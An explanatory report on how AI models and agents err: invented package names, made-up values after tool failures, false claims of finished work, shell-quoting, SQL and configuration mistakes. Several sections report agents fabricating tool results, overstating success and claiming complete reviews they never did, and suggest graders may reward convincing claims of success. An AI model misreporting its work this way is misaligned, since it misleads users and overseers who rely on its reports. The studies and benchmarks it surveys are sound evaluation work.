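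The comparison probably favors the newer models slightly, because Churilov corrected a counting error. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, `import yaml` uses the package PyYAML. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such lines as inventions even though the code was correct. Removing these false counts, and checking the live registries instead of lists from 2025, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Before these corrections, the rates ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%.

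Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that simple registry lookups also raise false alarms for modules such as `os` and `math`, which come with Python and are not listed in any registry. In tests of eight small open models, this error raised the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Other older figures may include the same error, though Churilov's earlier counts did not.

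All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a package exists. An earlier version of the study reported 127 such names, but 26 entries on that list were correct import statements. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extended a naming convention too far.

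Spracklen and colleagues released the questions in January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since the five models were tested. Those five also answered from memory, whereas an agent can look up a name in the registry before installing it.

Most of these invented names would cause a visible failure, because `pip install` stops with an error if the package doesn't exist. If somebody has since registered the name, the command installs their package without an error. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of the new packages contained malicious code. A model can also name a package that exists but does something other than what the user needs. The installation then succeeds, and Churilov's method counts the name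 as correct. The 3.6% to 5.0% range therefore mostly measures visible failures, and gives little information about how often models choose the wrong real package.

### Invented options and parameters

There is less evidence about invented options and interface calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports on 13 older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The prompt gave each tool's name and purpose but left out its parameters, the named inputs that a call must contain. Some models guessed plausible names, such as `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. Others copied the placeholder `param` from the example in the prompt. The tools checked these names and rejected the calls instead of running them with the wrong inputs.

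This shows what models do without documentation, but not how often they invent parameters when the prompt includes the full list, which many harnesses provide.

A wrong value in a correctly named parameter is more dangerous. Gurram ran the same tasks twice with seven of the models, and in the second run replaced one argument of the first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where every call, including the altered one, ran without an error, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points. Gurram inserted these errors, so the experiment measures the harm from a wrong value, not how often models write one.

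Models also invent names in shell commands. According to Djire and colleagues, Haque and colleagues found that models writing commands for the Go programming language made up module paths that looked like real web addresses.

Models sometimes invent rules about how a tool behaves. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 339 claims that coding agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 17 of them, the agent had stated an incorrect technical rule. One agent said a message was missing because a tool called Fractor does not print it in a dry run, which reports changes without making them. The user then provided dry-run output that contained the message.

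An invented rule can do more harm than an invented option because no program checks it. An agent working from the false rule that a command asks for confirmation before deleting anything may run it without other precautions. An invented option can also fail silently when a program ignores settings it does not recognise, and the user then wrongly believes that a time limit or backup is in place.

### Invented values after a tool fails

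An agent often needs a value that only a tool can supply, such as an account balance or the amount of free space on a server. If the tool fails, the agent can report the failure or state a value anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) tested this choice with 1,024 requests to fictional systems for banking, flights, medical results and other purposes. The harness forced the model to call the tool, which never returned a usable answer, however often the model retried.

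Sethi and colleagues called a response dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's output could not support, or if it declined with a false reason, such as a rule against disclosing balances. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given a short prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Across the 688 requests for something the tool was supposed to provide, 14.10% of its responses were dishonest.

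| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

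The model reported every failure that the tool signalled. It gave dishonest answers only when the tool returned "ok" and the model had to infer that something was wrong. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, the overall rate of dishonest answers was 10.17%, and a few (1.2%) came even after the tool had signalled an error.

These rates count repeating unusable output as if it were the answer as fabrication, so "the balance is [REDACTED]" falls in the same category as an invented sum. A person would notice the redacted balance at once, but a program that copies the answer into a database might not. The overall rate also depends on the mix of failures. Six of the eight types carried an "ok" status, and a system whose tools nearly always signal their errors would have a much lower rate.

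The model's instructions matter too. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. When they tested three of these prompts, the dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI. They used a simpler test procedure for the last two, so those rates aren't strictly comparable with the first.

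A short addition to the prompt cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. It required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and to choose FAILED if the tool had not returned a usable value. Telling the model to verify the output, without giving it a status to report, only reduced the rate to 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the wording. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an accepted alternative to answering. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because the status line makes admitting failure a valid response.

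The addition was less effective with the frameworks' own prompts. It reduced the rate from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. With CrewAI, tested on half the systems, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. These tests can't show whether the addition also makes models reject good data.

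Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Telling the models to rely on the tool's value increased fabrication by 17.49, 6.24 and 15.33 percentage points respectively, and telling them to verify the output reduced it. The smaller models had higher rates overall. The pattern across types of failure is more informative than the exact percentages, because all four models are well behind the current best and a larger model from the same family as the main one did the labelling.

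The results suggest that a harness or tool can turn hidden failures into signalled ones without a new model, for instance by returning an error when a necessary field is missing. An empty result is harder to handle, because it can mean that no matching records exist or that the agent queried the wrong database.

### Reports of work that did not happen

In the crudest kind of fabricated report, a model describes the result of a tool that never ran. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of recorded runs, depending on the model, and traced much of it to the harness, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response. When both were present, the harness accepted the answer and never executed the call. Some models wrote the call, made up a plausible result and answered from it. A harness can prevent this by stopping the model after each call and running the tool before the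 model continues.

Recent agents do run their tools, but they often overstate how much they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a test called OverclaimBench. An agent has to review a set of files in each of five tasks: planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit within every model's context window, and nothing prevented the agents from reading them all.

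Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set. They recorded every tool call and used a lenient standard that counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent's context. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final report with the record of which files the agent had read.

The test covered 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and four open models. Eleven did each task 20 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not read every file. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: in 52.8%, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5%, it did not mention the unread files. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

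| What the agent read and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The misses came from unread lines rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

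Delegating the work did not make the reports more accurate. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work under the first. The agents more often read every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Five tasks are also too few to represent all the work agents do.

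Yang and colleagues sampled reports that coding agents wrote during recorded sessions of real work with software developers, and compared each claim with the log of what the agent had done before writing it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private companies.

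Of the 339 challenged claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent added code to create the tables. The agent told the user that they would now exist, but the same errors returned. The code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each block of instructions began with a comment.

In another case, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed on the older version, which was still running. Such errors are harder to notice than an invented test run because the log contains a real check that passed. Users challenged the claims in this collection, and dealing with each problem then took them an average of 4.3 more messages.

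Users' accounts also suggest that misleading reports are common. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. In 17.3% of these failures, an agent misrepresented its actions, its tools, its sources or the state of the system. People post about failures they noticed and found annoying, so this is not a rate for agents in general. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate types of failure, and the types rated most severe tended to be those rated hardest to notice.

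### Why a model's own account cannot check its work

OverclaimBench shows that an agent's claim to have finished a job can be unreliable. Agents read at least part of every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if they also claimed a complete review in all 366 of those runs, more than half of such claims would have been false.

Training may be part of the reason. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if a grader reads only the final report, a model gets the same reward for convincingly claiming success as for succeeding, with less work. They point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and then trained it to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. OverclaimBench did not test the causes, so this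 explanation is a hypothesis.

Better training would not fully solve the problem, because an honest report can also be wrong. An agent that deleted the whole log directory with a misplaced `-delete` would see the same empty output that the correct command produces, and would report success. Asking it again would not help unless it checked the directory first.

When Sethi and colleagues tested a status line, at least 99.7% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports. The line states whether the tool's output contains the requested value, which the model can check by reading the output. It can't reveal that a normal-looking value is wrong. A model can also leave the line out, and 45.8% to 49.1% of the responses that did so contained a fabrication.

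A useful check therefore needs evidence from outside the report. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage by using the harness's log to identify files that an agent never opened. A model can help read the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and its log, and it found 59.7% of the unfaithful claims when asked a simple question and 87.0% when it followed their list of common errors.

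But the log contains only the agent's actions and the output it received. That was enough to expose the mistake about the "healthy" service, because the recorded output showed the older version. When a command returns nothing, as in the log deletion, someone has to inspect the system itself to check what happened.

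## Error rates and failure modes in shell commands

A model can get every name and value right and still write a shell command that does something unintended, because Bash, the usual shell on Linux, rewrites each line before running it, and the model has to predict the result. Current models predict it well when the command goes straight to the shell, but much worse when it passes through a second shell that they haven't been told about.

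### How the shell rewrites a command

Bash splits a line into words at the spaces. The first word is normally the program to run, and the others are its arguments. Before starting the program, Bash makes several substitutions, called expansions. It replaces `$name` with the value of the variable `name`, and `*` with a list of matching files. To expand `$(pwd)` or `` `pwd` ``, it runs the program `pwd` and substitutes the output.

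Single quotes switch all of this off. Double quotes protect spaces and asterisks, but Bash still expands dollar signs and backticks inside them.

Suppose the variable `f` holds the file name `sales 2026.csv`. The command `rm "$f"` deletes that file. Without the quotes, `rm $f` tries to delete two files, `sales` and `2026.csv`. Usually neither exists and `rm` prints an error, but if both exist, it deletes them without a message.

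### A file-writing task, character by character

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, test whether models can handle these rules. One task is to create a file called `out.txt` that contains exactly these two lines:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The naive solution is to put the text in double quotes after `echo`, a command that prints its arguments, and send the output to the file with `>`:

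```
echo "back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

Bash reads this from left to right.

| Text | What Bash does | What the file gets |
|---|---|---|
| `back\slash` | Keeps the backslash, which is special inside double quotes only before a few characters | `back\slash` |
| `` `date` `` | Runs the program `date` | The current date and time |
| Line break | Keeps it | A line break |
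| `'single'` | Treats single quotes inside double quotes as ordinary characters | `'single'` |
| `"double"` | Ends the quoted string at the first mark and starts another at the second | `double`, without quotes |
| `$(pwd)` | Runs the program `pwd` | The path of the current directory |
| `100%` | Keeps it | `100%` |

The file ends up with something like this:

```
back\slash and Sat Dec  5 09:30:00 UTC 2026 here
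'single' double /home/ana/task 100%
```

Three pieces of the text are wrong, but the command fails silently, with exit code zero and no error message, because `echo` printed what it received.

A correct command uses single quotes. The text itself contains single quotes, so the model has to write each of those as `'\''`, which closes the string, adds one literal quote and opens a new string:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
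'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

### Success rates when the command runs directly

QuoteBench has 56 tasks in 14 families, such as writing JSON, renaming files and recording a change in Git. Each family has one harmless version and three with awkward characters. The model gets one attempt, which runs in a fresh directory. A program called a validator then checks that the final state is exactly right, with no stray files. It accepts any command that produces that state. Li and colleagues tested the validators by damaging correct results in 197 ways, and the validators rejected every damaged result.

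Six hosted models wrote commands in two formats, either as the whole reply or in the command field of the provider's shell tool. The table shows their success rates over three trials at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | Plain reply | Shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.9% | 94.3% |
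| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.4% | 98.0% |

Most models did slightly worse with the shell tool, but this may be due more to the operating system than to the format. The models wrote the commands in macOS sessions, while the table shows results from Li and colleagues running them on Linux, where some standard programs take different options. On macOS, overall success was nearly the same for plain replies (96.8%) and the tool (97.0%). Gemini 3.5 Flash did 4.0 points worse with the tool on macOS and 10.0 points worse on Linux.

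### When a second shell reads the command

An agent running a command on another machine often wraps it in a second command, such as `ssh server "..."`. The local shell expands the text inside the double quotes, and the remote shell then interprets the result. Commands sent into containers can go through the same two steps.

Suppose a model writes this command to record a price:

`printf '%s\n' 'Price: $50' > price.txt`

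Run directly, it writes "Price: $50". Inside a wrapper it becomes:

`bash -c "printf '%s\n' 'Price: $50' > price.txt"`

The single quotes are now inside double quotes, so the outer shell treats them as ordinary characters and expands the variable. The shell replaces `$5` with its own fifth argument, which is empty, and leaves the 0. The file then contains "Price: 0", and the exit code is zero.

On July 31, 2026, Li and colleagues collected commands that eight models had written to run directly. They ran each command both directly and inside a wrapper that added an extra shell. The command text was identical in both runs, so only the extra shell could account for a difference. In the wrapper, the success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the 415 commands that worked directly, only 123 worked in the wrapper. The success rate fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points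 even on the harmless versions of the tasks, because models use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands too.

Li and colleagues then changed a sentence in the prompt so that it described the wrapper but gave no advice about quoting, and asked for new commands.

| Model | Original commands, run directly | Original commands, wrapped | New commands, wrapped | New commands, run directly |
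|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 80.4% |

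GPT-5.6-sol passed 53 of the 56 tasks directly. The wrapper reduced this to 17, a loss of 36 tasks, and the new commands brought it back to 51, a gain of 34. In percentage points:

−64.3 + 60.7 = −3.6

The wrapper breaks about two-thirds of the model's working commands, and the model makes up for this only when it is told about the wrapper. An evaluation that compared only the first and third columns would find a gap of 3.6 points and might miss this effect. The commands the model writes for the wrapper are also no safer in general. It has to write the price as `\$50`, and if that command runs directly, the backslash ends up in the file.

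A success rate therefore depends on both the model and how its commands are run. GPT-5.6-sol completed one fewer task than Gemini 3.5 Flash when commands ran directly, but 18 more when both models wrote commands for the wrapper.

More reasoning helps only a model that knows about the second shell. Li and colleagues compared six models with and without that knowledge at different effort settings. Without it, 23.2% to 33.9% of the models' commands passed in the wrapper, and changing the effort setting moved a model's rate by at most 5.4 points. When told about the second shell, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 39.3% at its lowest effort setting to 94.6% at its highest, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 reached 100% at their best settings. Models also adapted better when the awkward characters were visible in the request, as in the JSON tasks. Telling them about the wrapper didn't help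 on tasks that search for files by a name pattern.

The wrapper is a realistic test, because sending the original commands through a real `ssh` connection gave the same losses for seven models and differed by one task for the eighth. QuoteBench does not measure how often agents' commands go through a second shell.

A harness that adds the wrapper itself can avoid the problem by escaping the command, which means marking its special characters so that the outer shell doesn't interpret them. Escaping restored all 415 working commands, as did saving each command in a temporary script and running it. If the model writes the `ssh` wrapper, it has to get the quoting right itself.

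Replacing shell text with structured operations does not necessarily reduce errors. In a small pilot, two models succeeded in 25 of 36 attempts with structured operations and in 35 of 36 with Bash. The most common error was copying text from the instructions into the data along with its delimiters.

### What an exit code is worth

A harness usually returns a command's exit code to the model, and scripts use it to decide whether to continue. Li and colleagues checked how well exit codes identify failures in the comparison of plain replies and shell tools. They ran 4,368 commands in each of four conditions (two formats, two operating systems). Depending on the condition, 23.4% to 47.0% of the commands that left the wrong final state returned zero, the code for success.

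The proportion of failures that were silent varies widely, mostly because the total number of failures does. With the shell tool, 62 of 132 failures were silent on macOS and 52 of 222 on Linux. Linux had many more failures that returned an error, so silent failures were a smaller share of the total even though their number was similar. Silent failures made up between 0.9% and 1.4% of all commands, and almost the same share of commands that ran without error, because nearly all commands did. Three-quarters of the tasks contain deliberate traps, so the rate of silent failures for routine commands is probably lower.

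Bash's defaults hide further failures. When programs are joined with the `|` sign, so that each one's output feeds the next, Bash returns only the last program's exit code. Consider this database backup:

`pg_dump shop | gzip > shop.sql.gz`

If a script pipes `pg_dump` into `gzip` and `pg_dump` can't reach the database, `gzip` compresses an empty input and returns zero. An agent may read the error message that `pg_dump` prints, but a nightly job that checks only the exit code will record a successful backup. `set -o pipefail` makes Bash return an error if any program in the pipeline fails.

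Bash also carries on after a failed line in a script. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The model's script was meant to stop a media service, download an update and restart the service, but it didn't check whether the stop or the download had worked. If the download fails, the script can restart a partly updated service, and it will still return zero if its last line succeeds.

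A non-zero exit code can also be mistaken for a failure when the command worked correctly. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, so an agent that searches a log for errors gets a non-zero code when the log contains none.

### From matching text to checking effects

Researchers once scored shell commands without running them. NL2Bash, released in 2018, contains 9,305 instructions, each paired with a reference command. A 2020 competition based on it scored a model's command by how closely its programs and options resembled those in the reference.

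This method can reject correct commands and accept harmful ones. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h`, which both print the disk space that a directory uses. Their options and output formats differ, but either command answers the request. The log deletion with `-mtime +3` uses the same program and options as the correct one with `-mtime +30`, so a scorer that compares only programs and options would treat them as equal.

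InterCode (2023) ran the model's command and the reference command in identical containers and compared the resulting files and output. Westenfelder and colleagues checked its 224 tasks by hand and found that 102 had a faulty instruction, reference command or environment, and another 11 were duplicates. They corrected and extended the set to 300 instructions, each with two verified commands. They also had a language model compare the commands' outputs, and it judged whether two commands were equivalent with about 95% accuracy. This was a clear improvement, but a 5% error rate in the scoring is too high to rank models that succeed 97% of the time.

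Running a command in a test reveals only the damage that the test checks for. Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens point out in *Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (2026) that InterCode tracked changes only in chosen directories and missed changes to file ownership and permissions. A command that did its task but also deleted a configuration file outside those directories could pass. Jacobs and colleagues therefore monitored more of the system when they tested 22 small open models.

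BashBench, which Yu and colleagues published in 2026, contains 773 one-line commands and 179 scripts. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the newest models tested, and Llama-3.2-3B, a far weaker one, both passed 93.01% of the functional tests for one-line commands. No model scored higher, because 54 of the tests impose formatting or timing conditions that none of them met. On scripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both scored 91.06%.

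BashBench's functional tests also seem lenient. Llama-3.2-1B passed 89.91% of the tests for one-line commands, but only 84.22% of its commands were valid Bash, so at least 5.7% of its commands passed despite a syntax error. The scores are weak evidence that small models write shell commands as well as large ones, especially since QuoteBench's stricter validators separate models much more clearly.

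### Writing a command and planning a job

Newer benchmarks give an agent a whole task in a terminal and check the result. In one task described in Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the agent fits curves to laboratory measurements of graphene and saves the results in a file. The agent has to write valid commands, plan the steps, know something about the subject and keep track of the machine's state.

Scores on Terminal-Bench depend heavily on the version. In Vals AI's results for *Terminal-Bench 2.1* on October 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 87.64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.27%. Artificial Analysis, which runs the same version in a different setup, gives Claude Fable 5.1 the top score, 91.4%. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, on which the best result at release was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6-sol. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because the latest models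 all solved them in every attempt.

These scores are a poor measure of how well models write individual commands. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. The model's knowledge of Bash was the same in both tests, so it can't explain the 50-point drop. The new tasks are longer and cover more fields, and most of the added failures probably come from planning or missing knowledge. The software around the model also affects scores, as in QuoteBench. On version 2.1, Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% with another harness, Terminus 2.

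Users complain about agents' shell commands far more than a success rate of 95% to 99% would suggest. A programmer's blog post, *LLMs struggle with the shell, too* (May 2026), describes asking agents to build two versions of a program and find why their outputs differed. The agents repeatedly failed to rebuild the program after a change, or moved to the wrong directory.

Most of these errors occur because the machine isn't in the state the model assumed, rather than because of mistakes in quoting or syntax. The command might have been correct in the assumed state. QuoteBench can't detect such errors because every task takes a single command and starts in a fresh directory. Terminal-Bench can detect them, but its score doesn't separate them from other failures.

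The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose an agent wants to empty a directory called `build` and writes `cd build; rm -rf *`. If the directory doesn't exist, `cd` fails, but Bash still deletes the visible files in the agent's current directory. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, Bash would stop when `cd` failed, and the model's mistake about the machine's state would do no damage.

Other complaints are about quoting. To choose their tasks, Li and colleagues screened 412 public reports and read 34 in full. They attributed 17 to a model's faulty Bash command and 10 to the harness, so users sometimes blame a model for an error that the surrounding software introduced. Five of the 17 involved a second shell, where models are also weakest on QuoteBench. These complaints are compatible with near-perfect scores on the direct path. Like the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected,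 they can't show how common the problem is, because an agent that needs four attempts to write a file is more noticeable than a file with one wrong character.

The blog post's remedy is to have agents put their commands in a script. This sets the order of the steps, so the agent can't forget to rebuild, and it avoids the quoting problem in Li and colleagues' test. But the script itself can still be wrong. One agent's script for comparing image files reported a match when the images differed, and the programmer found the error only by running the script personally.

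## Queries, configurations and programs that run but give the wrong result

Queries, configurations and programs can give the wrong result without raising an error, even when they follow the rules of their language and everything they name exists. For example, a query can add up the wrong rows, or a firewall rule can cover the wrong addresses.

A wrong total from a query has the same format as a right one, and a tool that sets up cloud servers reports that it created them even if their settings are wrong. To notice the error, someone needs an independent idea of the right answer, but people often ask a model for a figure because they don't know what it should be.

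### A join that counts money twice

Companies usually spread their data over many tables. A query combines them with a join, which pairs each row of one table with the matching rows of another. Suppose a shop keeps its orders in one table and its parcels in a second, and someone asks for the total value of the orders that have shipped. A model writes:

```
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o
JOIN parcels p ON p.order_id = o.id;
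```

The join leaves out orders without a parcel, as it should. But it produces one row per parcel, so an order sent in three parcels appears three times.

| Order | Amount | Parcels | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 1 | $100 |
| 2 | $250 | 3 | $750 |
| 3 | $60 | 1 | $60 |
| 4 | $80 | 0 | $0 |

The shipped orders are worth $410, and the query returns $910. A correct query only asks whether an order has a parcel:

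```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE id IN (SELECT order_id FROM parcels);
```

Another attempt at a fix, `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, adds each different amount once. It returns the correct total of $410 here only because no two shipped orders have the same amount. If order 3 had also cost $100, the shipped orders would be worth $450 and this query would return $350. The original query is also correct when every order fits in one parcel, so testing it on a small sample may not reveal the problem.

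Queries that run but return the wrong result seem to be common once a model has the right table and column names. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a system for Oracle databases that shows the model the database's current structure and checks the names in its queries. The system removed nearly all of an estimated 469 failures caused by wrong names, and only 13 queries still stopped with an error. Another 174 ran and returned the wrong result, so about 93% of the remaining failures were silent. An estimated 60% to 70% of the silent failures grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level. The rest joined tables incorrectly, or dropped or reversed a filter.

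### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD and Spider 2.0 are the best-known current tests of how well systems write database queries. Each gives a system a question and a database, runs the query it writes, and compares the result with that of a human-written reference query. BIRD's databases have about seven tables on average. Spider 2.0 uses larger databases, often with more than 1,000 columns, and its most popular version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions.

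*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of September 24, 2026, the best system scored 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow, up from a best score of 23.8% at the benchmark's release. On BIRD the best score was 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for humans.

These scores are for whole systems, and the software around the model makes a large difference. On the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, scored 25.78% with the benchmark's own basic agent, 38.39% with Chat2DB-Agent and 61.43% with WindAgent.

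Some systems also use information about the test databases that was prepared in advance. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94.15% accuracy on Spider 2.0-Snow with Gemini 3 Pro and a "semantic layer", a curated description of what the data in each database means. A company without such descriptions shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

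High scores on one kind of database may not carry over to another. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), three systems with scores of 63% to 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 27% to 37% on a business database that stores records inside other records. The two tests measure accuracy differently, so the size of the drop is approximate.

### Faulty reference answers

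Many of the human-written reference queries are wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had an AI agent flag suspicious examples and SQL experts decide each case. They found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%) with published reference queries. The faults include ambiguous questions and wrong queries.

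Auditors disagree about how many faults there are. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate manual check that corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, or about 27%. Some of the difference probably comes from how strictly each team treated ambiguity, but even the lower rate is larger than the gap between most leading systems.

Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples, 48 of which needed changes, and ran 16 older systems on the original and corrected versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first, while GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth. For 12 of the questions that CHESS got right only after the correction, nothing but the reference query had changed, and 11 of CHESS's original queries matched the corrected reference. In five of the 12, the human annotators had counted duplicates because they left out `DISTINCT`,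 an error similar to the one in the parcel example. SFT CodeS-15B, a weaker system, had made the same mistake in two of these five and was marked correct against the faulty references.

This makes the 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow hard to interpret. XLANG Lab updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the release of the versions that Jin and Zhu audited, so the current fault rate may be much lower. If many faults remained, a system could score this high only by reproducing them. For example, an answer to any of seven questions passed only if the query removed quotation marks from the data, a step not stated in the question. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many tasks have several valid answers with different results, and that the benchmark's maintainers have kept revising the scoring.

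A low score can also make errors look more harmful than they are. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) examined 930 BIRD answers that the usual scoring marked wrong. In 627 of them, the result included unnecessary columns, usually one. A person reading the table could ignore an extra column, but a program expecting a fixed number of columns might fail.

### Infrastructure and network configuration

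Terraform is a program that reads a description of servers, databases and networks and creates them in the cloud. It rejects settings that it doesn't recognise, but if an optional setting is missing, it uses a default. For a standard database in Amazon's cloud, the default is to keep automatic backups for zero days, which turns them off. If a language model leaves out the backup setting, Terraform still creates the database and reports success. The user may find out that there are no automatic backups only when they need to restore lost data.

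Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, has a similar problem with labels. A network policy limits which traffic can reach programs with matching labels. Suppose the payment programs have the label `app: payments` and the model writes a policy for `app: payment`. Kubernetes accepts the policy, but it applies to nothing, so the payment service keeps working and still receives traffic that the policy should have blocked.

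Router configurations can fail in the same way. On many Cisco routers, an access rule needs the mask `0.0.0.255` to match the 256 addresses that begin with `10.0.4`, because 255 means "any value" in this kind of mask. Elsewhere in the same configuration, the mask for this range is usually `255.255.255.0`. The router accepts an access rule with that mask, but the rule matches every address that ends in 0, which includes only one of the intended 256. If the rule was meant to block that network, nearly all the network's traffic can still pass wherever a later rule allows it.

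A rule that blocks too little can stay in place until someone tests it or an intruder gets in, because nobody complains about it the way people quickly do when a rule blocks too much.

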